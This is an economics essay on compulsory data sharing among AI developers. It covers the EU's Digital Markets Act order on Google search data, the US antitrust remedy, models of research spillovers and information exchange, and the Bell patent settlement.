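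If the leader hides 10 of its 90 records, it still declares more than the laggard, so it still receives all 10 of the laggard's records and ends up with 100. But the central body now thinks the leader has more room to improve, so it calculates $k$ as 1.0125 instead of 1.0101 and gives the laggard slightly more data. This reduces the leader's profit from 0.5844 to 0.5839. If the laggard instead declares 5 of its 10 records, the central body aims for a lower precision and gives it only 0.04 of a record. The laggard's profit falls from 0.1804 to 0.1785, which eliminates its gain from sharing.

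This protection covers the number of records but not their quality. AI incident logs vary greatly in value, so a developer could send only the least useful ones. Colin-Mourre and colleagues also leave open whether firms could profit from claiming too much under a scheme that does not require them to deliver what they declare.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on the Expedia bookings, using their models' measured accuracy as $P$. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten simulated firms. Profits rose by 8% in the worst case, with two unequal firms and an easy task, and by 68% in the best case, with many similar firms and a hard task. The number of firms explains less of this difference than it seems to, because dividing a fixed total among more firms also makes their holdings more alike.

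No firm in these tests was nearly as dominant as the leader in the 90/10 example. In the most unequal pairs, the smaller firm had 60% as many records as the larger, a split of about 62 to 38. The 8% therefore can't be used to predict what a scheme would yield in a market with one dominant firm, and the paper lists more unequal markets as an open question.

The measured accuracy curves were not quite concave, so the proof of strategyproofness did not strictly apply. Colin-Mourre and colleagues therefore searched for profitable lies. When one firm under-reported and the rest were honest, it gained at most 0.038%. When two firms under-reported at once, neither gained more than 1.42%. Even the larger gain seems too small to justify the risk if an audit might uncover the lie. An administrator would have more trouble finding $P$, which requires training many models on datasets of different sizes.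 For the largest AI models, even one training run is very expensive.

### What Google has to share

The European Union instead requires Google to share its search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act. The duty has applied since March 2024, but according to the European Commission, nobody made meaningful use of Google's first offer. Google had removed between 90% and 100% of unique search queries from the data and had excluded AI chatbots as recipients. After two years of talks, the Commission issued a binding decision on 16 July 2026 that specifies what Google must do.

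The decision covers four kinds of data: what people typed, which results they saw, how Google ranked those results, and what people clicked. Google must hand over roughly the data it collects to improve its own search engine, altered to protect users. Recipients do not get Google's algorithms. Each recipient may receive the data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days after a search. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, adds that the records are daily and give a user's location by NUTS 3 region, the smallest unit in the EU's regional statistics.

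To qualify, a search engine or chatbot must have had at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU in the past year. It must also have offered the service for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. The second route will help well-funded AI start-ups, but a small new developer without investors has to wait until it has offered its service for two years.

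Recipients may use the data to interpret queries, to rank and retrieve pages, and to decide which pages to index. For a chatbot, this includes *grounding*, or finding current web pages to base an answer on. Recipients may not use the data for advertising, consumer profiling or training general-purpose models, and they may not systematically copy Google's results. These limits reduce Google's loss, because a rival can use the data to catch up in search but cannot lawfully use them to strengthen its other products.

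Google must also anonymise the data. It removes account names, IP addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link one person's searches. It deletes unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as passwords or street addresses. Finally, it generalises or deletes records until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients must keep the data in a closed environment and must not try to identify anyone. They must pass an independent audit before they receive the data, another within six months, and then one every year.

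Suppose the leader in the 90/10 example must share its records but gets nothing back. If such deletions leave the laggard with only half of the 90 records, it still obtains 83% of the gain it would get from all 90, because the first records help it most. With a tenth of them, it obtains 35%. A firm ordered to share can therefore protect itself only by withholding almost everything. These figures treat all records as alike, but rare queries are probably worth more to a small search engine than common ones, since its own users seldom type them, and the Commission's rules delete some rare queries too.

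### Whether a price based on cost is enough

The Commission's price formula starts from Google's *incremental costs*, the costs it has only because it shares data. These are the costs of preparing the data, storing them for recipients and sending them. Google may add a return on the capital this work requires, up to its average cost of capital. Each recipient pays the costs specific to it and a share of the common costs. Recipients split the recurring common costs equally, so a search engine with 50,000 users pays as much towards them as one with 50 million.

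The price does not include the profit that Google loses when users switch. We can estimate this gap with the 90/10 example. Under Article 6(11), data flow only from Google to its rivals. If the leader shares all of its records and receives none, its profit falls from 0.579 to 0.448, a loss of 0.131, which is slightly more than the 0.124 it would lose if the laggard shared too. The laggard gains 0.278. Suppose that preparing and sending the data costs the leader 0.005 and that the permitted return is 10%. The laggard then pays 0.0055, which covers the leader's expenses and offsets only 0.0005 of its 0.131 loss.

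In exceptional cases, Google may charge an additional margin if it shows that its own commercial use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting them, or if the recipient runs a search engine large enough to meet the law's thresholds for a gatekeeper. The margin, as a percentage, may not exceed the operating margin of Google's search business, and small and medium-sized companies never pay it. Even if the margin doubled the price in the example, the leader would receive only 0.011. Such a margin depends on the cost of sharing, which has little to do with how many customers the leader loses.

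There are still good reasons for a low price. The payment itself does not change total welfare, but a high price can prevent a data transfer that would have raised it. Once Google has prepared the data, another copy costs very little, so a high price that keeps a rival out sacrifices benefits that would have been almost free to provide. Auditors can also check costs, but nobody can directly observe how many users Google would have kept if it had not shared. An order to compensate Google for lost profit would therefore lead to long disputes.

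Such compensation would not prevent competition. If the laggard paid 0.131 in the example, it would keep more than half of its gain, and customers would still be free to switch. The objection is that the payment would leave the laggard less money to improve its product while the law is trying to help it catch up. The choice between the two prices is mostly about who should benefit, and the Commission has chosen the recipients and their users. As a result, Google's participation constraint fails, so its resistance was predictable.

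The model probably overstates Google's loss, since Google keeps its algorithms, engineers and computers, and its rivals get an altered and delayed version of its data. But some recipients have strengths that the model's laggard lacks. CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up* names OpenAI among the companies that would gain access. A company with a popular chatbot and weaker search results may win far more users from the same data than a small search engine could.

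### The dispute in Europe

The European Commission argues that Google has held more than 90% of the European search market for decades, and that this gives it data no rival can collect. Google uses the data to improve its search engine, which attracts more users and so more data. The Commission wants to keep this advantage from extending to Google's AI chatbots. It also argues that Google will keep every incentive to innovate because it doesn't have to share its technology. Keeping the algorithms private protects Google's investment in them, but it is weak evidence that Google will still invest as much in collecting data that rivals will now receive at cost.

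In September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the company would have to hand over people's private searches without sufficient anonymisation, Reuters reported in *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search engine rivals*. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy and stands to receive the data, called the anonymisation robust. Its spokesperson said an appeal would only gain Google time.

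Both companies have a commercial interest in what they say about privacy, but the risk of harm to users still belongs in total welfare. The Commission says that the technical and contractual safeguards together reduce the risk of identification to an insignificant level. Google and the Commission both ran tests during the proceedings. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen them if new tests show a weakness, although a review cannot undo an earlier leak.

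Google has also asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order while the case continues. Macfarlanes explains that Google must show a credible case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in its favour. Lost profit is a weak basis for such a request because EU courts generally regard financial losses as reparable. This may be one reason Google has stressed privacy, since it can argue that data shared with rivals could not be recovered if it later won. In the only ruling so far on a similar request under the Digital Markets Act, the court refused to suspend TikTok's designation as a gatekeeper because its owner, ByteDance, had not shown concrete, irreparable harm. Macfarlanes considers Google's request stronger because it concerns specific duties. It also expects Google to argue that Article 6(11) covers search engines but not chatbots.

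In early November 2026, the court had not announced when it would rule on the suspension. Unless the court intervenes, Google must communicate its prices and start sharing the data in January 2027.

### The American order

A US court has also ordered Google to share search data, but as a remedy for breaking the law. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. In September 2025, he ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

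He also ordered Google to *syndicate* its results, which means letting those competitors show them on their own pages, largely on ordinary commercial terms. A rival can offer good results while it builds its own technology, and it pays Google a commercial fee for them. The European decision does not include syndication, and recipients under it may not use the data to systematically reproduce Google's results.

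The case for compensating Google for lost customers is weaker in the United States than in Europe. A court that has found a company kept its customers illegally has little reason to order compensation when the company loses some of them. In Europe, the duty to share applies because the Commission has designated Google Search a gatekeeper service, and the proceedings that led to the July decision did not examine whether Google had broken the law. Yet in ordinary cases the European price excludes any payment for lost customers.

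Google appealed the American ruling in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Google also asked Mehta to suspend its duties to share data and syndicate results until the appeal was over. It did not ask him to suspend the limits on its contracts with phone makers and browser companies.

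## How compulsory sharing changes investment

In the earlier examples, the leader already had 90 records and then shared them. But records cost money to collect, and a firm that knows its rival will receive every one of them may collect fewer. On the other hand, each record it collects improves two products instead of one.

Suppose the leader has 45 records and can buy another 45 for 0.06, in the same units as profit. The laggard has 10, and customers choose between the two developers as in the precision model. Without a mandate, the extra records raise the leader's profit by 0.071, so it buys them. If the leader must give the laggard all its records and gets none back, which is roughly Google's position in Europe, the extra records would raise its profit by only 0.046, so it doesn't buy them. They would also have raised the laggard's profit by 0.027, making the combined gain 0.073, which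 is more than the records cost.

The mandate has therefore prevented a worthwhile investment, but total profit is still higher with it. Under the mandate, both firms can use the 45 records, and together they earn 0.832. Without it, the leader buys the extra records and keeps all 90 to itself, and together the firms earn 0.697 after the cost of buying. Total profit would be highest, at 0.845, if the leader bought the extra records and shared everything. So a fall in investment after a mandate is weak evidence that the mandate did harm.

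Sharing can also prevent duplicated work. If two developers would each spend 6 to find the same flaw in a training method, a rule that requires the first to publish its finding saves 6. But each developer may then wait for the other to spend the money, including on safety.

### Spillovers and joint research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, built the standard model of this trade-off. Two identical firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Firm $i$'s cost per unit is

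$$A - x_i - \beta x_j,$$

where $x_i$ is its own research and $x_j$ is its rival's. The spillover $\beta$ is near 0 if research helps only the firm that does it, and near 1 if it helps the rival just as much. A sharing mandate raises $\beta$. Research costs $\gamma x_i^2/2$, so twice as much research costs four times as much. Customers pay a price of $a - bQ$ when the firms produce $Q$ in total.

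Once both firms have done their research, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}.$$

The rival's research affects firm $i$'s sales through the factor $2\beta - 1$. That research lowers firm $i$'s costs but also makes the rival a stronger competitor. When the rival does more research, firm $i$ sells less if $\beta$ is below 0.5, because the harm outweighs the cost savings, and more if $\beta$ is above 0.5.

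When each firm decides on its research separately, it chooses $x^*$. When the two firms set their research jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does $\hat{x}$:

$$x^* = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (2-\beta)(1+\beta)}, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (1+\beta)^2}.$$

Joint decisions lead to more research when $1+\beta$ exceeds $2-\beta$, that is, when $\beta$ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, research partly serves to take sales from the rival, so firms do less of it when they decide together. Above 0.5, research brings the rival a benefit that a firm deciding alone ignores, so firms do more of it when they decide together.

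The table uses $a = 30$, $A = 20$, $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$. The last column shows what would be chosen by a planner who counted customers' gains and also set the firms' output.

| Spillover $\beta$ | Research per firm, separate decisions | Research per firm, joint decisions | Best for total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.61 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.43 | 5.00 |

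If a mandate raises the spillover $\beta$ from 0 to 1 and the firms still decide separately, each does half as much research. But each firm now benefits fully from the other's research as well as its own, so its unit cost falls by 1.25 with or without the mandate, and customers pay the same price. Each firm's research bill drops from 3.1 to 0.8 because the firms no longer duplicate work, and its profit rises from 10.9 to 13.3, so nobody is worse off. The cost savings would be equal whatever numbers were chosen, because $(2-\beta)(1+\beta)$ has the same value at 0 and at 1.

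Research remains far below the best level. If the firms set their research budgets jointly, research would rise from 0.63 to 1.43 per firm and the price would fall from 22.5 to 21.4. A sharing mandate may therefore work better if competing developers are also allowed to agree on research budgets. The fear of competition law that Felstead describes could prevent such agreements. But if the firms share little, allowing them to cooperate can reduce research. With no spillover, joint decisions cut it by more than half.

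A complete merger is worse for customers than cooperation on research alone. At $\beta = 1$, merged firms would do even more research, 1.67 each, but sell 6.7 units instead of 8.6. The 1988 article also claimed that, for small spillovers, full cooperation brought research closest to the best level. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990) corrected this claim. When $\beta$ is 0.4 or less, firms that compete in both research and production come closest.

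A law cannot simply set $\beta$ to 1, because an AI developer can hand over its files without lending the staff who know how to use them. In their 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin associate $\beta = 1$ with perfect communication, such as firms might achieve in a shared laboratory. They expect spillovers to be larger for general research than for applied development, and larger between firms that make standardised products.

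Both firms gain from the mandate in this example because they are identical and each gets back as much as it gives. A leader that does most of the research would get back much less than it gives.

### When use itself produces the data

AI developers also learn from running their products, since every use of a model can add to its logs. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) studies this kind of learning, with robots and self-driving cars as its main applications. Deploying a warehouse robot is an investment in data because, besides doing useful work, the robot produces data that will make robots more productive in the future.

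Two identical firms choose their capacity (the number of robots, say) in each of two periods, and cannot reduce it later. Firm $i$'s profit is

$$\pi_i = \eta_{\min}\, r K_i - \tfrac{1}{2} c_1 K_i^2 + \delta\left[\eta(N)\, r\,(K_i + E_i) - \tfrac{1}{2} c_2 E_i^2\right].$$

Here $K_i$ is firm $i$'s capacity in the first period, $E_i$ is the capacity it adds in the second, $r$ is revenue per unit of output, $c_1$ and $c_2$ scale the cost of adding capacity, and $\delta$ is the weight on the second period. Each unit of capacity produces $\eta_{\min}$ in the first period and $\eta(N)$ in the second, where $N$ is the amount of data. More data always raise $\eta(N)$, but by less with each addition. $N$ is the firm's own first-period capacity if data are kept separate, and the sum of both firms' first-period capacities if data are pooled.

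Tong and Manea compare separate data, pooled data with each firm choosing its own capacity, and pooled data with a planner choosing for both. They prove that the firms' total profit is lowest with separate data and highest with the planner. (They call this total "welfare", but it leaves out customers.)

A firm in the pool could still choose the capacity it would have chosen alone. Its costs would be the same and it would have more data, so it would earn more than it would alone. The capacity it actually chooses must be at least that profitable. The planner could copy the firms' choices, so it cannot do worse than they do.

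For a numerical example, let $r = \delta = \eta_{\min} = 1$ and $c_1 = 2$. Adding capacity in the second period is too expensive to be worthwhile. Let $\eta(N) = 1 + N/(N+2)$, so data can at most double productivity.

| Arrangement | Capacity per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| Pooled data, each firm chooses | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| Pooled data, planner chooses | 1.41 | 1.66 |

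Pooling raises profits by 16%, but the firms still invest less than the planner would, because each ignores the benefit to its rival. If one firm added a little capacity, the other would later earn about 0.12 more per unit added. A subsidy of 0.12 per unit would lead both to choose a capacity of 1.41. In this example the subsidy would hardly be worthwhile, because the shortfall in investment costs the firms only about 0.2% of their profit. Tong and Manea prove the order of the three arrangements, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the numbers used.

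Firms that pool their data invest less than the planner would, but deploy slightly more than firms with separate data. Pooled data make every unit more productive, which raises the value of capacity. But the rival's data have already brought some of the available improvement, so a firm's own data add less. Pooling raises deployment if learning continues at a steady pace and lowers it if learning levels off quickly, although the firms' total profit still rises in that case.

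These results depend on a fixed price. A firm loses nothing when its rival improves, because the rival takes none of its customers and doesn't push the price down. The firms must also be identical, and their profits must have a single peak as capacity rises, so that each case has one solution. Tong and Manea suggest that if firms differed, those with little data might free-ride on those with a lot, but they leave this for later work.

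In a second version, the price falls as output rises instead of staying fixed. If both firms' capacity is fixed, they gain from pooling only if it raises the industry's total revenue. Suppose the price is $10 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output. If pooling raises output from 3 to 4, revenue rises from 21 to 24 and the firms would share voluntarily. If it raises output from 5 to 6, revenue falls from 25 to 24 and they would refuse.

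Tong and Manea conclude that compulsory sharing is least likely to be beneficial for necessities, because people don't buy much more of them when the price falls. That is right if we count only the firms' gains and losses. But in the example where output rises from 5 to 6, the firms lose 1 and customers gain 5.5, so total welfare rises by 4.5. The change would happen only with a mandate or a payment.

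If firms expect lower prices, they may deploy less, which would reduce the customers' gain. Tong and Manea do not extend their ranking to this case. In their simulations, pooling slightly reduces early deployment where extra output lowers the price only a little, but increases it where the price falls quickly, even though the firms lose by sharing in that case. They therefore advise against a uniform mandate or subsidy. An authority applying their model to AI would need to know how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper.

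### When openness makes a developer raise its price

A mandate can also affect investment by companies that build products on someone else's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a company a *deployer* and gives Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several developers, as one example. A deployer has to adapt a model to its product, which is easier if the developer publishes weights, documentation and tools.

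The model has two periods. In the first, an established developer (the incumbent) sets a fee and a level of openness for its AI model. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting it, which determines how good the product is and how much people use it. In the second period, a new developer (the entrant) offers another AI model at a low fee. Both developers choose full openness because there is no later period in which openness could hurt them. The deployer picks one of the two AI models and again chooses its effort.

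| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | Deployer's revenue per unit of use | 5 |
| $c$ | Scale of the adaptation cost | 1 |
| $w_H$, $w_L$ | High and low fee per unit of use | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| $\eta_1$ | Incumbent's openness in the first period | 0 to 1.5 |
| $k$ | How much experience with the incumbent's model lowers the cost of adapting it again | varies |
| $\gamma$ | How far the incumbent's openness also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt (public reuse) | 1 in the main version |

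An effort of $Q_1$ in the first period costs the deployer $cQ_1^2/(1+\eta_1)$. In the second period, experience divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's model by $1+kQ_1$, while public reuse divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by $1+\gamma\eta_1$. If both developers charge the low fee, the deployer stays with the incumbent when

$$kQ_1 \ge \gamma\eta_1.$$

The incumbent can therefore keep the deployer as a customer by publishing less, or by charging a low fee at first so that the deployer gains more experience. Xu and colleagues show that the incumbent chooses among three strategies. Under *harvest*, it charges the high fee, stays fully open and lets the deployer leave. Under *defend*, it charges the high fee and restricts openness enough to keep the deployer. Under *dominate*, it charges the low fee, which lets it be more open and still keep the deployer.

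When $k = 0.26$ and $\gamma = 1$, an incumbent under no mandate chooses Dominate, with a fee of 0.5 and an openness of 1.41. If a law requires full openness, 1.5, the deployer will leave in the second period whatever the incumbent charges. The incumbent then has no reason to keep its first-period fee low, so it raises the fee to 2.5. The deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and its second-period effort rises only from 13.6 to 14.1.

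The entrant gains 7.0 from the mandate. The deployer, one of the companies that openness was supposed to help, loses 7.1, users lose 2.8 and the incumbent loses 1.7, so total welfare falls by 4.6, or about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an *openness trap*.

At $k = 0.21$, the same mandate raises total welfare from 58 to 154 and leaves the fee unchanged at 2.5. Without it, the incumbent chooses Defend, with an openness of only 0.36. At these illustrative values, the formulas imply that the mandate has no effect when $k$ is at most 0.192, raises welfare when $k$ is between 0.192 and about 0.257, and lowers it from there up to 0.267, where the analysis stops. In this example, the trap occurs only in a narrow range of learning speeds, and the loss never exceeds 9%, which is much smaller than the potential gains.

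It also needs strong public reuse because of how the incumbent's profits compare under the three strategies. The table shows the most the incumbent can earn under each. Under Defend and Dominate, its profit approaches that maximum as $k$ nears the upper limit of the analysis.

| Strategy | Fee in the first period | Deployer in the second period | Incumbent's highest profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Leaves | 7.81 |
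| Defend | High | Stays | $7.50 + 1.41\gamma$ |
| Dominate | Low | Stays | $5.63 + 4.22\gamma$ |

When $\gamma$ exceeds 2/9, Defend can beat Harvest, so some incumbents restrict openness to protect their business. Dominate can beat Defend only when $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. A mandate makes the incumbent raise its fee only if it would otherwise have chosen Dominate, so a mandate never lowers welfare when $\gamma$ is below 2/3, even if the incumbent would have restricted openness. For every $\gamma$ above 2/3, a mandate lowers welfare at some values of $k$.

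The incumbent's profits rise with $\gamma$, even though public reuse helps its rival, because Xu and colleagues consider only cases in which the incumbent would lose its customer under full openness. When public reuse is weak, these are cases in which the deployer learns little from experience. The incumbent then has less future business to protect, so a low first fee isn't worth the lost revenue.

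The values 2/9 and 2/3 are specific to this example and should not serve as legal thresholds. Small changes can remove the trap. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25 and $k = 0.26$, the mandate lowers welfare if the deployer has no other costs, but raises it if each unit of use costs another 0.25. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience helps it adapt the entrant's model too. If entering the market is expensive, an incumbent may restrict openness to keep the entrant out. At the illustrative values, a mandate that ends this exclusion raises welfare when the entry cost is moderate.

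The results apply to public release, not to confidential disclosure to a regulator, which does not make a rival's model easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their analysis covers investment in adapting models but not in training them. If a mandate made developers train weaker models, that loss would add to any loss from a trap.

### The Bell patents

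In the 1950s, the Bell System had a monopoly on telephone service in the United States. The government sued it for shutting other companies out of the market for telecommunications equipment. In the 1956 settlement, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telecommunications (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*).

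To find out whether other inventors used Bell's patents, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) looked at later patents that cited them. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, gives the period as the following five years. The economists estimated in their working paper that compulsory licensing increased innovation building on Bell's patents by 17%, mainly through young and small companies.

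Schnitzer, one of the study's economists, explains in the talk *Does Compulsory Licensing Work as an Effective Antitrust Tool?* that licensing worked in other fields but much less in Bell's own. AcaWiki links this to Bell's position as both the dominant producer and the dominant buyer in telecommunications. A newcomer with a free licence could have made telephone equipment but would still have had trouble selling it. Similarly, an AI start-up that receives a leader's data may still lack customers or chips, and the data may be more useful to companies in other industries.

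The 17% measures what inventors built on Bell's patents, not whether Bell cut its own research. Bell gave up royalties and the power to refuse a licence, but in another version of the paper, Schnitzer, Watzinger and colleagues point out that the settlement let it remain a vertically integrated monopolist. It could therefore still profit from research that improved its telephone network. An AI developer without a protected market would be less able to offset what it lost by sharing.

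Patents also differ from logs and model weights because they are already public, so a licence adds only permission to use the invention. Logs and weights are usually secret, so a mandate to share them gives rivals information as well as permission. This could make both the benefit to rivals and the loss to the leader larger than they were for Bell. A count of patents also does not measure total welfare, since some patents are worth far more than others.

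The settlement's most important feature for investment is that it covered patents Bell already had, so it could not discourage the research behind them. Google's duty in Europe also covers future searches, so it affects the return on data Google has yet to collect. A one-time duty to share old records would avoid most of this effect, as long as developers believed the government would not impose another.

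## Compute data and the response of rivals in the market

Google's search records and Bell's patents help recipients make better products. A list of a competitor's chips can change what the recipient does next, but it doesn't improve anyone's product. A developer that learns its competitor's data centres are full can sign up the customers the competitor cannot serve. If it learns that the competitor has spare machines, it may scale back its own plans.

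Economists have studied such responses since the early 1980s among firms that exchange figures on costs and demand. Their results depend partly on whether the firms choose quantities (Cournot competition) or prices (Bertrand competition), as in the data-sharing models. They also depend on whether the uncertainty is *private*, concerning only one firm, such as its own cost, or *common*, concerning every firm, such as next year's demand for AI.

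### When each firm knows only its own cost

Two firms sell the same product and choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, which results in a price of $p = a - q_1 - q_2$. Firm $i$'s cost per unit, $c_i$, has mean $m$ and variance $s$ (the average squared distance from the mean), and one firm's cost reveals nothing about the other's. If costs are secret, each firm can only expect its rival to produce the average amount, $(a-m)/3$. If both firms disclose, each can respond to the other's actual cost. The best outputs are

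$$q_i^{\text{secret}} = \frac{a-m}{3} - \frac{c_i-m}{2}, \qquad q_i^{\text{disclosed}} = \frac{a-2c_i+c_j}{3}.$$

At its best output, a firm's expected margin per unit equals the number of units it sells, so its expected profit is the average of $q_i^2$, which is the square of its mean output plus the variance of its output. Mean output is $(a-m)/3$ whether or not the firms disclose their costs, so disclosure affects expected profit only through the variance. The variance is $s/4$ if costs are secret and $4s/9 + s/9 = 5s/9$ if both firms disclose, so disclosure by both raises each firm's expected profit.

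Customers' gains are $Q^2/2$, where $Q$ is total output. Disclosure cuts the variance of total output from $s/2$ to $2s/9$, so the variance term in customers' expected gains falls from $s/4$ to $s/9$. Total welfare still rises, by $17s/36$.

For example, let $a = 150$ and let each firm's cost be 12 or 48 with equal probability.

| Own cost | Rival's cost | Own output, costs secret | Own output, costs disclosed |
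|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 49 | 46 |
| 12 | 48 | 49 | 58 |
| 48 | 12 | 31 | 22 |
| 48 | 48 | 31 | 34 |

When the firms' costs differ, disclosure moves 9 units of production from the higher-cost firm to the lower-cost one. When both costs are low, the firms produce less than before, and when both are high, they produce more. Each firm's average profit rises from 1,681 to 1,780, while customers' gains fall from 3,281 to 3,236. Customers lose because disclosure makes output vary less, and they gain more from high output than they lose from low output. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found the same pattern. He also showed that firms would agree to an industry-wide exchange voluntarily, so a mandate would change little.

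They would agree, however, only before they knew their own costs. A firm with a cost of 48 earns 961 on average if costs are secret and 820 if both firms disclose, because a low-cost rival expands when it learns that the firm's cost is high. Disclosure raises the average earnings of a firm with a cost of 12 from 2,401 to 2,740. A developer could therefore support a disclosure rule when it doesn't know how its costs will compare with its rivals', and oppose the rule after learning that its costs are higher.

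Secrecy may not protect the weak firm for long, even without a mandate. If firms can prove their costs, a low-cost firm will do so, and rivals will assume that a silent firm has high costs. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, point out that this inference can fail when rivals are unsure whether the silent firm knows its own cost. A mandate would then reveal information that rivals could not infer from the firm's silence.

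### When one firm knows more about demand

Now suppose costs are zero and demand is uncertain. The intercept $a$ has mean $\bar a$ and variance $s$, and only firm 1 knows its value. Without disclosure, firm 2 always produces $\bar a/3$, while firm 1 produces $\bar a/3 + (a-\bar a)/2$. With disclosure, each produces $a/3$. Disclosure again leaves average outputs unchanged, so the comparison depends on the variance terms. The example columns use an intercept of 96 or 144, with equal probability.

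| | Variance term, secret | Variance term, disclosed | Example, secret | Example, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed firm's profit | $s/4$ | $s/9$ | 1,744 | 1,664 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | $s/9$ | 1,600 | 1,664 |
| Customers' gains | $s/8$ | $2s/9$ | 3,272 | 3,328 |
| Total welfare | $3s/8$ | $4s/9$ | 6,616 | 6,656 |

Disclosure helps the informed firm when demand is weak, because its rival cuts output from 40 to 32. It hurts the firm by a larger amount when demand is strong, because the rival expands output to 48 when each sale is worth more. On average, disclosure lowers the informed firm's profit by 80.

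The developer's rival gains only 64, so the rival would not pay enough to buy the information. A mandate could still be worthwhile because customers gain 56.

Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied firms that each receive a private signal about demand and then choose quantities. She found that in the only equilibrium, no firm shares its signal. Clarke (1983) found that firms never all want to pool such signals across the industry unless the signals are perfectly accurate or worthless. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, showed that when two firms sell competing products and choose quantities, they conceal their information, and this never maximizes total welfare. Compulsory disclosure has a clearer justification in this kind of market than in any other in this literature.

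### When firms choose prices

The incentives reverse if firms choose prices. *Information Transmission* (Gal-Or, 1986) sets out the four combinations for two firms, which are as follows for competing products.

| What is uncertain | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for everyone's product | Conceal | Disclose |
| Each firm's own cost | Disclose | Conceal |

A firm that learns demand is strong will raise its price, which helps its competitors. Firms that compete on price therefore share demand forecasts willingly, so a mandate would add nothing. Vives also found that better information about demand lowers total welfare under price competition.

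Revealing its costs hurts a firm that competes on price. If the firm reveals a high cost, its rival charges more and some customers switch to the firm, but it earns little on each of them. If it reveals a low cost, the rival cuts its price and takes customers on whom the firm would have earned a lot.

Raith (1996) traced most of these results to two effects, which Currarini and Feri summarise. A firm gains when its rivals learn about its own position. When they learn more about theirs, it gains under price competition but loses under quantity competition. News about demand tells rivals about both. (The cost-and-price combination is an exception, because Currarini and Feri's profit formula has no term for a high-cost firm earning less on each customer it gains.)

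Similar products and a large number of firms make it less attractive to pool demand information. In Raith's model, firms that choose quantities gain from complete pooling only if

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} < \frac{2}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of firms, $\varepsilon$ measures how much a rival's output lowers a firm's price, and $\delta$ measures how much its own output does. With two firms, the ratio must be below 2/3, and with five, below 1/3. For identical products it is 1, so firms never agree to pool.

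### Which case fits compute data

Data on a developer's existing chips describe only that developer, so the uncertainty is mostly private. But chips limit output more than they add to cost, and Richter (2013), in *Incomplete Information in Cournot Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when firms don't know each other's capacity.

In one of Richter's examples, the price is $5 - q_1 - q_2$, production costs nothing, and each firm has a capacity of 1 or 5 with equal probability. A small firm always produces 1. A large firm that doesn't know its rival's capacity produces 1.8. It expands to 2 if it learns that the rival is small and cuts back to 1.67 if it learns that the rival is large.

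| Own capacity | Rival's capacity | Own profit, capacities secret | Own profit, capacities disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.52 | 2.78 |

Averaged over all four rows, a firm gains slightly, from 2.92 to 2.94, and customers gain, from 4.08 to 4.14. But a small firm does worse, falling from 2.6 to 2.5. Requiring developers to publish their capacity could therefore hurt the small developers that a competition authority usually wants to protect.

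Richter's formulas imply that disclosure lowers firms' average profit if the small capacity is more than about 79% of what each firm would sell without a capacity limit, and harms customers if the small capacity is less than about 15% of that amount. Total welfare rises in both cases, as long as large firms have room to expand.

Disclosure can reduce total welfare if firms lack room to expand. When Richter cut the large capacity from 5 to 1.8, a large firm that learned its rival was small could no longer expand, but one that learned its rival was large still cut back. Disclosure then lowered customers' gains from 4.08 to 3.85 and total welfare from 9.92 to 9.82. If the limit were below 1.67, every firm would run at full capacity whatever it knew about the others, so disclosure would have no immediate effect. This last case may be the most realistic if AI developers are short of chips, at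 least until they can build more capacity.

A developer that doubles its order for future chips probably expects demand to grow, and its competitors can use that forecast without paying for the research behind it. This resembles the demand example, where the informed firm loses but customers gain. A rule that covers only installed capacity would reveal less of the forecast than one that also covers orders.

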